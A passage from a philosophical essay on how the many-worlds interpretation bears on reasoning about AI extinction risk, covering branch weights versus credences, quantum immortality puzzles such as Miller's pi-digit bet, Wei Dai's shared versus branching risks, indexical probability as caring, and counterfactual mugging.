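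Someone who accepts both conditions can still learn about the danger from other evidence. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom estimated how often a cosmic event such as vacuum decay sterilises a region of space. Their evidence was the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, rather than its survival since then. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because a planet that forms late needs its region to have lasted longer. Thomas reports that their method gives an average interval of at least 2.5 billion years between events, with 95 per cent confidence. Using survival directly raises that figure to about 4.5 billion years, so excluding it makes the estimate less than twice as pessimistic.

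## If humanity is likely doomed, does it still survive in some branches?

Some people argue that if many-worlds is true and extinction has a probability of 99 per cent, humanity is guaranteed to survive in 1 per cent of branches. Some critics use this argument to accuse Eliezer Yudkowsky of inconsistency, because he accepts many-worlds and also expects advanced AI to kill everyone. They say his own view of physics implies that things will turn out well in some branches, and that the people there will have nothing to complain about.

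The argument would work if quantum events were going to decide whether humanity survives and we knew that it would die in branches with 99 per cent of the total weight. But someone who puts extinction at 99 per cent is usually reporting a credence, and most of her uncertainty may be about a fact that is the same in every branch. For example, she may not know whether alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) is feasible with the time and methods available. Humanity may die in almost every branch if alignment is not feasible, and may survive in almost every branch if it is easy. The branches do not divide 99 to 1 in either case.

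The word "worlds" makes this mistake easier to make. People who write about AI risk often refer to "the worlds where alignment is easy", by which they mean possibilities consistent with what they know. This usage probably comes from modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, and is older than the many-worlds interpretation. Someone can talk this way without believing in quantum branches.

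### The same wrong answer everywhere

Suppose a computer runs a ten-minute calculation whose correct answer is 63, but a programming mistake makes it return 62. By the time it finishes, the world has divided into an enormous number of branches, and the computer returns 62 in practically all of them. Before it finished, a user who suspected a mistake might have had a credence of 1/2 that the answer would be wrong, but she should not have concluded that it would be wrong in half of the branches.

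The computer returns 63 in a few branches, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit in its memory. Suppose a given flip has a probability of 10<sup>−12</sup> and error correction allows a calculation to fail only after 200 independent flips. The probability of failure is then 10<sup>−2400</sup>. If all the world's computers together performed 10<sup>22</sup> such calculations a second, we would expect one failure every 10<sup>2370</sup> years. If many-worlds is true, the calculation still fails in some branches.

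The Earth is much less predictable than a computer. Quantum noise affects the weather, and it affects which people are born, because it helps determine how DNA recombines when eggs and sperm form. A war, an economic collapse or a lucky discovery could prevent an AI catastrophe in some branch even if alignment is extremely hard. Humans are therefore overwhelmingly likely to survive in at least one branch, and critics of the 1 per cent argument go too far if they suggest that there may well be no such branch.

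But the branches in which humanity survives might have a total weight of 10<sup>−3</sup> or 10<sup>−300</sup>, and a person can't work out which from her credence in extinction. If the weight is small enough, she has more reason to hope that she is wrong about AI or quantum mechanics than to hope that she will end up in one of those branches.

### Two ways to be 10 per cent sure

Consider someone with a credence of 0.9 that alignment is infeasible and 0.1 that it is easy. To make the example exact, suppose that humanity survives in one-billionth of branches by weight if alignment is infeasible, and in all but one-billionth if it is easy. Her credence that humanity will survive in her own branch is

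0.9 × 0.000000001 + 0.1 × 0.999999999,

or almost exactly 0.1. In general, a person's credence in survival should equal the average of the shares she considers possible, weighted by her credence in each. From a credence of 10 per cent we can infer that the average is 10 per cent, but not that any of the shares is close to it.

A second person, by contrast, knows that a quantum event will decide the outcome and that humanity will survive in exactly 10 per cent of branches.

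| | Alignment is infeasible or easy | Known 10 per cent share |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that our branch survives | 10% | 10% |
| Credence that most branches survive | 10% | 0 |
| Credence that two branches drawn at random both survive | 10% | 1% |
| Credence that at least one of 100 random branches survives | 10% | 99.997% |
| Expected share of branches that survive, if ours is lost | About one in a billion | 10% |

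The two people would accept the same simple bet on survival in their own branch, but they should respond differently to research. A convincing demonstration that alignment was easy would raise the first person's credence in survival from 10 per cent to nearly 100. The second already knows everything relevant, so no discovery about AI would change hers before the quantum event happened.

Real uncertainty about AI is probably a mixture of these cases. Governments might respond well in some branches and badly in others, and alignment might be just hard enough for such differences to matter. Even people who insist that some branches survive tend to agree that most of our uncertainty is about how the world works rather than which branch we will be in.

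### Neighbours who might pay

The last row of the table matters to people who hope that successful branches could help lost ones. In one proposed bargain, surviving humans could offer resources to the AIs in their own branch or simulate AIs from other branches, and in exchange an unaligned AI elsewhere would spare its humans. The pseudonymous commenter interstice, in *All of interstice's Comments + Replies*, suggested that unless alignment is completely impossible, branches where humanity succeeds should have at least roughly comparable weight to branches where it fails.

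That doesn't follow if "not completely impossible" expresses a credence. The first person in the table thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that alignment is easy. She should expect many neighbouring branches to succeed mainly if her own does. If hers fails, she should conclude that alignment was almost certainly infeasible and that nearly all the neighbouring branches failed too.

In 2024, participants in an online discussion of such bargains argued over how small the successful share might be. One pessimist about alignment guessed that if people fail at alignment, the branches in which the same people succeed have a weight far below 2<sup>−75</sup>, which is the chance that 75 fair quantum coins all land a particular way, or about 1 in 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The pessimist chose this number because it was roughly the smallest share at which the survivors could still obtain a single star for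 the lost population, and did not mean it as an estimate of how many survive.

This guess was about the share of branches, and the pessimist was much less certain about humanity's fate. The pessimist argued that the laws of physics and the present state of the world had probably settled the outcome, but that nobody knew what it was. For example, people did not yet know how open the public was to argument, or how sensibly governments would act if public opinion changed.

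Two opponents replied that nobody who believed in such a small share should be working on AI safety. Suppose a 35-year-old researcher expects her life's work to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 billion. A small quantum difference at her conception would have produced a different person, so it could have changed the risk by about that much, which is vastly more than 2<sup>−75</sup>. Even within the last ten years, quantum noise could have prevented a week of illness. One extra week in a 20-year career would add about a thousandth of her contribution, lowering the risk by 1 in 10 trillion.

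The reply is partly right, since small events can affect history in many ways. But the figure of 1 in 10 billion is an average over her credences, not necessarily the change in the share of branches. She might have credence 0.9 that alignment is too hard for her work to make a difference, and 0.1 that it is feasible and her work saves one branch in a billion. Her expected contribution is then 1 in 10 billion, but if alignment is that hard, nothing about her birth or health would save any branches. One of the opponents acknowledged that the argument averaged over such facts and was not quite right as stated.

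The pessimist also accepted that choices matter mainly in situations where the outcome still depends on them. A person can reasonably work on those situations while thinking them unlikely, just as someone in a deterministic universe can have a reason to act even though only one outcome was ever possible.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The pessimist agreed that 75 well-chosen quantum coin flips, starting fifty years earlier, could very likely have saved a doomed Earth by changing which people were born. The same number would very likely not be enough once people could hear an AI's self-replicating factories approaching. For a doomed Earth in 2024, the pessimist guessed that more than 75 would be needed, but had not thought about it in detail. Going further back therefore increases the share of branches that survive, but the people in them are less likely to be the same people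 or to care about us in particular.

### A digit and seven coins

Some people think that, if many-worlds is true, a person should always expect to find herself in a branch where she survives, because she will never experience the others. This idea is called quantum immortality. In *Forever and Again*, Turchin (2018) treats it as a special case of a more general immortality, which assumes that the universe is very large, though not necessarily because of quantum branching, and that a person can survive as a copy.

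The economist James Miller devised a puzzle about what someone who believes this should expect, and he and Turchin present it in a joint essay. Before going to sleep, a woman guesses the tenth digit of pi. While she sleeps, someone tosses seven quantum coins and kills her unless her guess was right or all seven land heads. Her guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and the coins have a 1 in 128 chance of all landing heads.

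If she ignores quantum immortality, she can work out what to believe on waking from Bayes' rule. She was certain to wake if her guess was right and had a 1 in 128 chance of waking if it was wrong. Her credence that it was right is therefore

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/128),

or about 93 per cent.

Suppose she believes in quantum immortality. When she goes to bed, she is sure she will wake, and she knows the calculation will then make her 93 per cent confident of her guess. It seems she should already be that confident. If so, she can predict a digit of pi by arranging for someone to kill her if she guesses wrong.

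Miller finds this nonsensical and argues for the opposite conclusion. Her guess is either right in every branch or wrong in every branch, so quantum immortality cannot make it right. If it is wrong, she will still survive in the branch where all the coins land heads. The guess has a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, so she should expect to survive because of the coins.

| | Credence that the guess is right | Credence that all seven coins land heads |
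|---|---|---|
| Before sleeping, ignoring quantum immortality | 10% | 0.8% |
| After waking, by ordinary conditioning | 93% | 7% |
| Assuming that she survives whatever the digit is | 10% | 90% |

### Where the calculations part

Both calculations use Bayes' rule, but they differ in the chance that she wakes if her guess is wrong. That chance is 1 in 128 under ordinary conditioning, and 1 if she assumes that she will survive whatever the digit is. Under that assumption, waking is equally likely whether her guess is right or wrong, so it is no evidence about the digit.

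To be 93 per cent confident at bedtime, she would have to use both numbers at once. She would need a chance of 1 to be sure that she will wake, and a chance of 1 in 128 to treat waking as evidence that she guessed correctly. But if she is certain to wake whether or not she guessed correctly, waking is not evidence that she did.

We can see the mistake by dividing the night into 128 equally weighted branches, one for each possible result of the coins. If her guess is right, she wakes in all 128, and it is right in every one. If it is wrong, she wakes in only one, where it is still wrong. The share of surviving branches with a correct guess is therefore either 100 per cent or zero, not 93 per cent. Turchin writes that, from the outside, about nine in ten surviving copies owe their survival to a correct guess. That is true only if we count the survivors from both cases together, and one of those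 cases is mathematically impossible. Anyone who goes from "most survivors guessed correctly" to "I will probably turn out to have guessed correctly" is treating the digit as though it varied between branches and she could end up in one where it matched her guess.

The ordinary calculation avoids this mistake because it uses 0.1 and 0.9 as credences in two answers, only one of which is possible, and weights each by how likely she was to wake if it were true. If 12,800 people tried the experiment with different digits, about 1,280 would guess correctly and survive. Of the other 11,520, about 90 would survive because of the coins. So 93 per cent of the survivors would have guessed correctly, compared with 10 per cent of everyone who took part. A survivor can therefore be 93 per cent confident in the morning that her guess was right, even though she had reason to be only 10 per cent confident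 the night before.

A believer in quantum immortality can still hold a credence of 10 per cent in the morning without contradicting herself, if she refuses to treat her survival as evidence. She then reasons like a cold war survivor who thinks that every history exists and includes only survivors in her reference class. SIA gives 93 per cent if each waking is counted in proportion to its branch's weight.

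The puzzle also changes if the guess varies between branches. Suppose a quantum device picks her guess and she goes to sleep without looking at it. The digit is still the same in every branch, but her guess is right in a tenth of them. Among the surviving branches, though, her guess is right in 93 per cent by weight, whatever the digit is. If quantum immortality is true, she can expect to wake in a branch where her guess is probably right, but she can't use this to predict the digit because she doesn't know what she guessed. Once she looks, her guess is the same in every branch that follows, and she is back in Miller's original puzzle.

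Turchin raises a similar complication. In a large enough universe, people exactly like the participant take part in experiments with other digits, so some of them guess correctly even if she does not. If she cannot tell which experiment she is in, her uncertainty about the answer is partly about her location. Turchin points out that the difficulty of alignment differs from the digit because it would be the same for every civilisation.

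### The puzzle applied to AI

In Miller's version about AI, someone who expects extinction sees two ways humanity could survive. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she is wrong about the danger. Humanity could also be extremely lucky, which has a probability of 1 in 128. Luck varies between branches, but if she is wrong about the danger, she is wrong in all of them. If she is also convinced that she will survive, which explanation should she expect to be true?

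By the same arithmetic as before, ordinary conditioning on survival makes it about 93 per cent likely that she was wrong about the danger. If she instead assumes that she will survive whether or not AI is dangerous, it remains 90 per cent likely that she was right and will survive by luck.

Turchin and Miller (2025) conclude that anyone who combines these beliefs must reject simple Bayesian reasoning about the cause of her survival or go beyond it. This seems too strong, because Bayes' rule gives a definite answer once she states how likely she is to survive in each case. The difficulty is that quantum immortality replaces the physical probability of survival with certainty, and Bayes' rule cannot show whether that replacement is justified.

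They suggest that the answer could affect how people invest and what they say in public. Someone who cares about her reputation among survivors might not want to warn about AI if survival will probably prove the warnings wrong. But if humanity survives only through amazing luck, later generations may consider those who warned them wise. Similarly, a long-term investor benefits only if she lives to spend the money. If the warnings were right, AI will have become very powerful and shares in a company such as Microsoft may do especially well, whereas the warnings may have been wrong because AI reached human level in only a few areas.

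The investor can take this into account without relying on quantum immortality. If she compares the returns in the cases where she survives, weighting each case by its ordinary probability, she will give 93 per cent of the weight to cases in which the danger was overstated. She will give most of the weight to lucky escapes only if she assumes in advance that she survives.

Miller and Turchin offer three responses. First, the person could give up on estimating the probabilities or ignore quantum immortality. Second, she could accept that quantum immortality lets her predict a digit of pi. Third, she could accept what they call a future anthropic shadow, in which events that will help her survive are already more likely to appear around her. They find the first two so unsatisfactory that they think the third deserves serious consideration. But their own counterargument is that a person who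 guesses wrong survives anyway because of the coins. That already avoids the prediction of pi without requiring any present sign of future survival.

### Signs of an escape still to come

The future anthropic shadow differs from the anthropic shadow of Ćirković and colleagues, which concerns how survivors estimate past dangers. Turchin's usual example is a war over Taiwan, which could slow the development of AI by destroying factories that make many of the most advanced chips. Some writers suggest that if people are certain to survive, they are more likely to find themselves in a history heading towards such a war. These writers have cited shortages of graphics processors and supply problems during the pandemic as signs of the same effect. Turchin doubted the evidence of a shortage because Nvidia looked set to make 3 million H100 processors in 2024.

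Suppose that a war happens in 10 per cent of branches by weight, and that humanity has a 50 per cent chance of surviving AI if there is a war and a 1 per cent chance if there is not. Afterwards, 5 per cent of the original weight contains survivors who remember a war and 0.9 per cent contains survivors who do not, so about 85 per cent of survivors, by weight, will remember a war. But a person living before the AI catastrophe should expect a 10 per cent chance of war, because the catastrophe has not yet killed anyone in either kind of branch.

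Quantum immortality doesn't raise that figure if it works separately along each path. Someone in a branch without a war will survive in the 1 per cent of its continuations where humanity is lucky, so her survival is guaranteed without a war. To get a future anthropic shadow, she would have to count her future selves before the catastrophe and let their numbers affect what she should expect to see today. Turchin suggests that we might treat a person's whole path through time as randomly drawn, with paths that have more future observers being more likely. He admits that this has not been shown, and it is unclear how the future weight would affect the present. A person who accepted the idea would also have to expect quantum events to depart from the Born rule whenever they affected her chances of survival.

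Turchin limits this kind of shadow to events that are not predetermined. He also considers a "logical anthropic shadow", in which she would find that AI was producing diminishing returns or that some alignment method worked better than expected. A reply to embee in *embee's Shortform* similarly uses "future anthropic shadow" to mean that a person is more likely to be in a world where alignment is easy. Both claims are about a fact that is the same in every branch, and they repeat the mistake of the woman who becomes confident of her guess at bedtime. If alignment is hard, there may be hardly any branches where it works.

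SIA does not support the stronger claim, although Turchin compares the two. If alignment is easy, more people will exist later, but there are no more people now waiting to see whether AI will kill them. Under SSA, counting those later people leads to the Doomsday argument, which favours the hypothesis that alignment is hard.

Turchin extends the idea to ageing. According to one theory, ageing is a biological program that scientists might switch off. According to another, it results from many separate mechanisms that would be much harder to stop. If a person's future survival were evidence about such facts, she could conclude without examining any cells that the first theory was probably true, because she would live longer if it were.

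### Is anyone guaranteed to survive?

These arguments use quantum immortality as a premise for the sake of the puzzle, but having a successor who survives is not by itself a good reason to expect to survive. Under the Born rule, the woman in Miller's puzzle should give herself only about a 10.7 per cent chance of waking. She gets 100 per cent only if she discards the branches where she dies and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

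*Looking for answers about quantum immortality* questions whether a person should expect to survive indefinitely if many-worlds is true. Some moments of her life would lie arbitrarily far in the future, but their total weight would be extremely small, and most of the weight would belong to moments within a few decades of the present. On this view, she should not expect to find herself in the distant future, although some successor of hers will.

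Supporters of many-worlds may find it harder to reject quantum immortality than this suggests. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* examines idealised cases and argues that rejection is defensible but has methodological and metaphysical drawbacks. These conflict especially with the austere version of many-worlds favoured by Carroll, Papineau and the philosopher David Wallace, which tries to add as little as possible to the physics.

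Someone who accepts the guarantee still has to decide when it takes effect. Miller's coins land before anyone tries to kill the woman. If her guess is wrong, she is at first alive in 128 equally weighted branches, and the coins save her in only one of them. If quantum immortality applies only at the moment of danger, she survives in each of the other 127 because the killing itself somehow fails. She then has only a 1 in 128 chance of having been saved by seven heads, and may wake up badly injured. Turchin replies that the branch with seven heads has far more weight than all the branches where the killing fails. This is true if we compare all the survivors together the next morning, but not if the guarantee applies separately to each branch as the danger arrives. His counterargument about the wrong guess followed branches separately, so he needs to explain why he now compares all the survivors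 together.

The guarantee also applies to a person, not to humanity. *Quantum immortality and AI risk* lists ways someone could outlive an AI catastrophe that kills almost everyone else. Aliens might rescue her, she might become part of the AI, or she might find that she had been living in a simulation. The paper argues that an observer who sees no catastrophe under way is still more likely to survive in the majority of worlds, where AI is aligned or does not exist. But if alignment is infeasible everywhere, worlds with aligned AI may not be a majority, or may hardly exist. She would then have to survive either because AI does not exist or through one of the stranger escapes, most of which would leave her with few other humans.

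## Should the kind of uncertainty change what you choose?

Two risks can give you the same chance of survival without being equally bad. Suppose that many-worlds is true and you have to let one of two doomsday machines run. One destroys the Earth if a quantum coin lands heads, and the other destroys it if an uncomputed digit of pi is even. Your credence in surviving is 1/2 either way. But the quantum machine is certain to leave the Earth intact in half of the branches, by weight, whereas the other machine will destroy it in all of them or in none.

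Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, would choose the quantum machine. He considers losing every branch much more than twice as bad as losing half of them, and he doesn't think this is a bias.

Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, has the same preference. In his version, a powerful being called Omega makes the same offer in every branch that contains some version of you. Under option A, Omega destroys the universe if the trillionth digit of pi equals the trillionth digit of e. Under option B, Omega destroys it if a random digit from a quantum generator is 0. Each option carries a 10 per cent risk, but only A could destroy every branch. Dai asks how much more risk we should accept under B before the two options become equally bad.

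### Which risks do the branches share?

Dai uses the example to distinguish logical risks to humanity from physical ones. His logical risks are that AI safety requires solving metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress), that it requires very difficult global coordination, and that dangerous synthetic biology is easy. His physical risks include nuclear war, a natural pandemic, an asteroid strike, and a failure to coordinate on AI when doing so would not have been especially difficult.

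Most of Dai's logical risks are not purely logical. How easily someone could make a dangerous organism depends on chemistry, and the laws of nature could have been different. How much coordination AI safety requires depends partly on mathematical facts about algorithms, but also on how people and governments behave. The branches we usually compare still share these facts, which is enough for Dai's purpose because his preference depends only on whether all branches would be lost together. "Shared risks" is therefore a better name for his logical risks, since they affect every branch or none, while branching risks affect only some.

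Whether a risk is shared depends on which branches we compare. One commenter pointed out that an asteroid heading for the Earth in our branch is probably heading for it in most other branches too. Dai replied that people with exactly your experiences exist in many bundles of branches, which began from different conditions. Asteroid positions are the same within a bundle but differ between bundles. A large impact could therefore end humanity throughout one bundle, which would contain only a small fraction of the people with your experiences.

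Most real dangers, including the danger from AI, are a mixture of shared and branching risk.

### How much worse is losing everything?

Let *s* be the share of branches, by weight, in which humanity survives, and let *V*(*s*) be the value someone places on it, scaled so that *V*(0) = 0 and *V*(1) = 1. Under a shared risk of *q*, humanity survives in every branch with probability 1 − *q* and otherwise in none, so the expected value is 1 − *q*. Under a branching risk of *p*, humanity is certain to survive in a share 1 − *p* of the branches, so the value is *V*(1 − *p*).

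If value is proportional to the number of surviving branches, then *V*(*s*) = *s*, and equal risks are equally bad. Suppose instead that value is the square root of the share, so each additional branch matters less than the one before. The two risks are then equally bad when √(1 − *p*) = 1 − *q*, or *p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)².

| Shared risk | Equally bad branching risk, if value is proportional | Equally bad branching risk, if value is the square root |
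|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.99% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.99% |

On Dai's question, the square root implies that we should accept a risk of up to 19 per cent under option B to avoid the 10 per cent risk under option A.

Other curves lead to stranger choices. If someone cares only that humanity survives in at least one branch, she should accept any branching risk below 100 per cent to avoid even a tiny shared risk. If she especially wants there to be no branch where the catastrophe happens, her value might be the square of the share of branches where humanity survives. She would then prefer a shared risk to a branching risk of the same size, and would consider a branching risk of 29 per cent as bad as a shared risk of 50 per cent.

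One commenter defended a curve like the square root by saying he cares more about there being some humans than about there being more of them. Another, in a comment he later withdrew, noticed that his preference about the coin was narrow. He would not care which coin the machine used if it kicked a puppy instead of destroying the world, and he would care less about the coin if the destruction were painful. This makes sense if suffering adds up across branches but the continued existence of humanity does not.

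Magnus Vinding, in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, defends the proportional view for suffering. He is answering the philosopher David Pearce, who thinks many-worlds should make us drive ultracautiously, because every accident that has a small chance of happening does happen in some branch. Vinding replies that extreme caution also causes harm, by making people less effective at preventing suffering. He thinks we should minimise expected suffering whether there is one world or many. He adds that in a large enough universe every such accident happens somewhere, so many-worlds gives people who already believe in such a universe no new reason to change how they drive.

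### Copies and koalas

Dai traces his preference to a case he describes in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. Omega tells you that humanity lives in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running on separate computers. The organisation that maintains them is nearly out of money. It can shut down 99 copies and keep the last one running, or gamble on a 1 per cent chance of saving all 100, with a 99 per cent chance of losing them all. On average, one copy survives either way, but Dai prefers the option that is certain to keep one. He thinks additional copies of the same lives add little value.

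Another reader added 50 more copies to the example, all safe and run by somebody else, and thought it would then be more reasonable to have no preference. Taking the square root of the number of copies shows why. Without the extra copies, keeping one for certain is worth √1, or 1, while the gamble is worth 0.01 × √100, or 0.1. With them, keeping one for certain is worth √51, or about 7.14, and the gamble is only slightly worse, at 0.01 × √150 + 0.99 × √50, or about 7.12.

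The same applies to extinction. Suppose our branches contain only a hundredth of the people whose survival someone values, and the rest are safe in other bundles of branches or on distant planets. If she again values the survivors at the square root of their total number, a 50 per cent shared risk to our branches is as bad to her as a branching risk of 50.06 per cent. A person would therefore strongly prefer branching risks only if nearly everything she values is at stake together.

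The simulations also differ from branches because they all contain the same people living the same lives, while branches soon contain different people with different lives. Closing one simulation therefore destroys no life that isn't also lived elsewhere. Dai says that his intuition does not fully extend to quantum branches, and that he has no theory to explain why. Many people reject the intuition even for exact copies when the experience is bad. One of Dai's readers quotes Bostrom, who finds it implausible that torturing someone would be less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed somewhere else.

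One critic of Dai's preference imagined two koalas in separate rooms. You can either kill both with probability 1/2 or be certain to kill one, chosen at random. An average of one koala dies in each case, so the critic asked why the second option should be better. Anticipating the reply that our own survival makes the extinction case different, the critic placed the risk 100 years in the future, when everyone now alive would be dead.

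Dai answered that surviving branches might gain from the loss of others. If humanity is living in simulations, its descendants might escape into a larger universe and have to share it with their counterparts from other branches. Each branch would get a larger share if fewer survived. Surviving branches might also get better terms in bargains with other civilisations, because what they offered would be scarcer.

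The critic suggested that intuitions like these depend on "doors" between worlds. If a door connects two rooms of animals, killing all those in one room is less serious because animals from the other will repopulate it. The critic then asked whether doors between branches are more likely than doors between a possible world and an impossible one. We can't build either kind today, but an advanced civilisation might build both by simulating what is on the other side.

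Dai doubted that the two were equally likely. He could not see how anyone would simulate a world in which AI safety did not require metaphilosophy if it actually does. It might be feasible to simulate a world with a different digit of pi, but he thought people would have fewer reasons to do so. The critic replied that advanced AI systems would have to reason about impossible worlds anyway, to work out what would have happened if some mathematical fact had been different.

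If there are no doors, the koala objection is hard to answer except by appealing to the preference itself. Some people do have such preferences, as in an example from Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, where a runaway trolley threatens your whole family. You might care about how many of them survive, but also at least a little about making sure that someone does. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't show that someone who only counts expected survivors is making a mistake.

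### Making the branches less alike

Anyone who prefers branching risks might try to turn shared risks into branching ones. Sempere proposed doing this by making important decisions with quantum random numbers. Suppose humanity has a 50 per cent chance of extinction and every branch will have the same fate. If a quantum choice could create two groups of branches with independent fates, the chance that at least one group survived would rise from 50 to 75 per cent, although no individual's chance of survival would improve.

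Sempere suggested using a quantum coin for large decisions, such as whether a major charitable foundation should invest in OpenAI. Smaller choices, such as the colour of a house, have almost no effect on the risk. If nobody knows whether the investment would make a catastrophe more or less likely, the coin at least ensures that the foundation makes the right decision in half of the branches, though it makes the wrong one in the rest.

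Randomising lowers the chance of a good outcome when one option looks better. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that policy X will save humanity and policy Y will destroy it, and 0.4 in the reverse. If governments choose X in every branch, her credence in survival is 60 per cent. If they choose X in a share *w* of branches and Y in the rest, the plan's value under the square-root rule is 0.6√*w* + 0.4√(1 − *w*). This peaks at 0.72 when *w* is about 69 per cent, compared with 0.6 for choosing X everywhere. But her credence in survival would then be only 54 per cent. Everyone alive would have to accept a greater chance of dying for the sake of a more even distribution across branches.

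Choosing policies by quantum randomness also can't help against a danger that no policy could avert. Sempere became less enthusiastic about the idea after readers pointed out that ordinary quantum noise already makes histories diverge, and that at least some branches will almost certainly survive anyway.

### Probability as a measure of caring

Garrabrant's preference fits with a more general view, on which indexical probabilities are not beliefs. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considers four accounts of probability. On the first, only one possible world is real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one it is. On the second, all possible worlds are real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one we are in. On the third, some worlds are more real than others, and probabilities measure how real each one is. On the fourth, all possible worlds are real, and a world's probability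 measures how much a person cares about what happens in it.

Dai leans towards the last account. On all four, a person's starting probabilities seem arbitrary, because she must choose them before she has any evidence. This is troubling if the probabilities are beliefs, but not if they are values, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

You can care more about a world without wanting it to be the actual one. Garrabrant gives the example of a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. On this view, he cares nine times as much about the futures in which it lands heads as about those in which it lands tails. He would rather receive a dollar if the coin lands heads than if it lands tails, even though he does not hope for heads.

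Garrabrant applies this account only to indexical uncertainty. If a person prefers a reward that will go to 99 per cent of her copies over one that will go to 1 per cent, her preference is about how the copies should fare. Her uncertainty about a digit of pi is still a belief, because there are no people in a world with the other digit whom she could care about.

For most decisions, it makes no difference whether we treat an indexical probability as a belief or as a measure of caring. Expected utility theory multiplies each probability by a utility, and the product is the same whichever factor we call caring. The distinction can matter when we act for someone else. Suppose a friend is about to be copied, with one copy waking in a red room and the other in a blue room, and you can leave a present in only one of them. She gives the red room a probability of 70 per cent, and you think it should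 be 50. If her figure is a belief, you might ignore it as mistaken. If it measures how much she cares about each successor, there is nothing to correct, and you should leave the present in the red room. By contrast, if she is 70 per cent sure that a digit is odd and you have calculated that it is even, you should use your own answer.

As with Armstrong's coupons, choices may not reveal which of the two a number represents. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi (2026) offers Sleeping Beauty a bet each time she wakes. She can choose to receive a chocolate if the coin landed heads, or with probability *p*. The value of *p* at which she has no preference is supposed to be her credence in heads.

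If two chocolates that she will forget are twice as good as one, betting on heads is worth 1/2. The alternative contributes 1/2 × *p* from heads and 1/2 × 2*p* from tails, so the two bets are equally good when *p* is 1/3. But she might think that having an identical, forgotten experience twice is no better than having it once, and so care only about the chance of getting at least one chocolate. After tails, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)². Setting the new total equal to 1/2 gives 3*p* − *p*² = 1, so her odds change to a *p* of about 0.382 even though her opinion about the coin stays the same.

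The main objection to the caring account is that it seems to permit wishful thinking. One reader asked Dai why, if every possible world is real, he should not care only about worlds where everything turns out well. Dai replied that people do not have such values. Even someone who accepted that all possible worlds are real would probably not put all her money into lottery tickets. This explains why the account would not change most people's behaviour, but not why someone who did buy the tickets would be wrong. The reader also answered that he had tried wishful thinking when he was younger and it had not worked. That answer depends on probabilities being beliefs that experience can correct, which the caring account denies.

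In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi accepts much of this freedom. Garrabrant proposed caring about worlds in proportion to the simplicity of their mathematical laws, which reproduces the usual scientific preference for simple theories. Matolcsi finds it about as appealing to care about worlds in proportion to how dramatic they are. He still behaves almost as if simple physics were true, because a person whose surroundings look orderly probably has little influence over the most dramatic worlds. He roughly estimates that only about 1 per cent of his decisions' influence is on worlds he values for reasons other than mathematical simplicity.

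Caring about locations does not by itself justify preferring the quantum doomsday machine. If a person values each branch separately and adds up the results, losing half of the branches for certain is as bad as a 50 per cent chance of losing them all. Preferring the quantum machine makes sense only if the value she places on saving one branch depends on what happens in the others.

### Vaccines for two

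The independence axiom, a basic assumption of expected utility theory, seems to rule out this kind of dependence. It requires that, for any outcomes A, B and C and any probability *p* above zero, you prefer A to B if and only if you prefer "A with probability *p*, otherwise C" to "B with probability *p*, otherwise C". For example, if you prefer tea to coffee, you should prefer a ticket that gives you tea on heads and water on tails to one that gives coffee on heads and water on tails. The water is irrelevant to the choice because you will never have it together with the tea or the coffee.

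Dai argues that this reasoning fails when the probability is indexical, because what happens at one location can affect the value of what happens at another. In his example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives you vaccine A if you are the original and vaccine B if you are the copy. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works.

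Suppose that exactly one of the vaccines works and that each is equally likely to work. You and your copy will press the same button, since you reason identically. If you both press A, there is a 1 in 2 chance that you are both protected; otherwise, neither of you is. The same is true of B. If you both press C, one of you is certain to be protected, so C is best.

If you apply the axiom with a probability of 1/2 that you are the original, then "A if I am the original, A if I am the copy" should be as good as "A if I am the original, B if I am the copy", because the vaccines are equally good. But the second option, which is what button C does, is better. We cannot put a value on "I receive vaccine A" without knowing what the other person receives.

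The best reply is to apply the axiom to complete outcomes instead. Giving A to the original and B to the copy is one outcome, which protects somebody for certain, while giving A to both is another, which protects somebody with probability 1/2. The only uncertainty left is about which vaccine works, and the axiom applies to that without difficulty. So we can keep expected utility theory, as long as we assign utilities to whole worlds instead of to places within them. Dai anticipated this reply and pointed out that the probability of being the original then plays no part in the decision.

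He is right about that, but the example doesn't require anyone to be unsure who she is. Suppose two sisters are going to different clinics and want at least one of them to be protected. They too should choose different vaccines, even though each knows who and where she is. The axiom seems to fail because two people exist at once and their results matter jointly. A digit of pi could not help them in the same way, because if both sisters took A when some digit was even and B when it was odd, they would always receive the same vaccine.

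The same reply works for Garrabrant's preference. If an outcome is a complete description of all the branches, then "half the branches survive" is one outcome, and someone can value it more than half as much as "all the branches survive" without violating the axiom.

### Paying for a coin toss you lost

In all these examples, people choose before they learn the result. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov describes a choice made afterwards. Omega, which is completely honest and can predict what you will do, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. It explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails.

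Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing. You could not have promised beforehand to pay, because you did not know about the game until it was over.

Nesov specifies that the coin lands the same way in practically all branches, so almost nobody anywhere receives the $10,000. With a quantum coin, the decision would be much easier, because your counterpart in the heads branch would receive $10,000 if you are the kind of person who pays. Paying would then be worthwhile as long as you valued a dollar for her at more than a cent for yourself.

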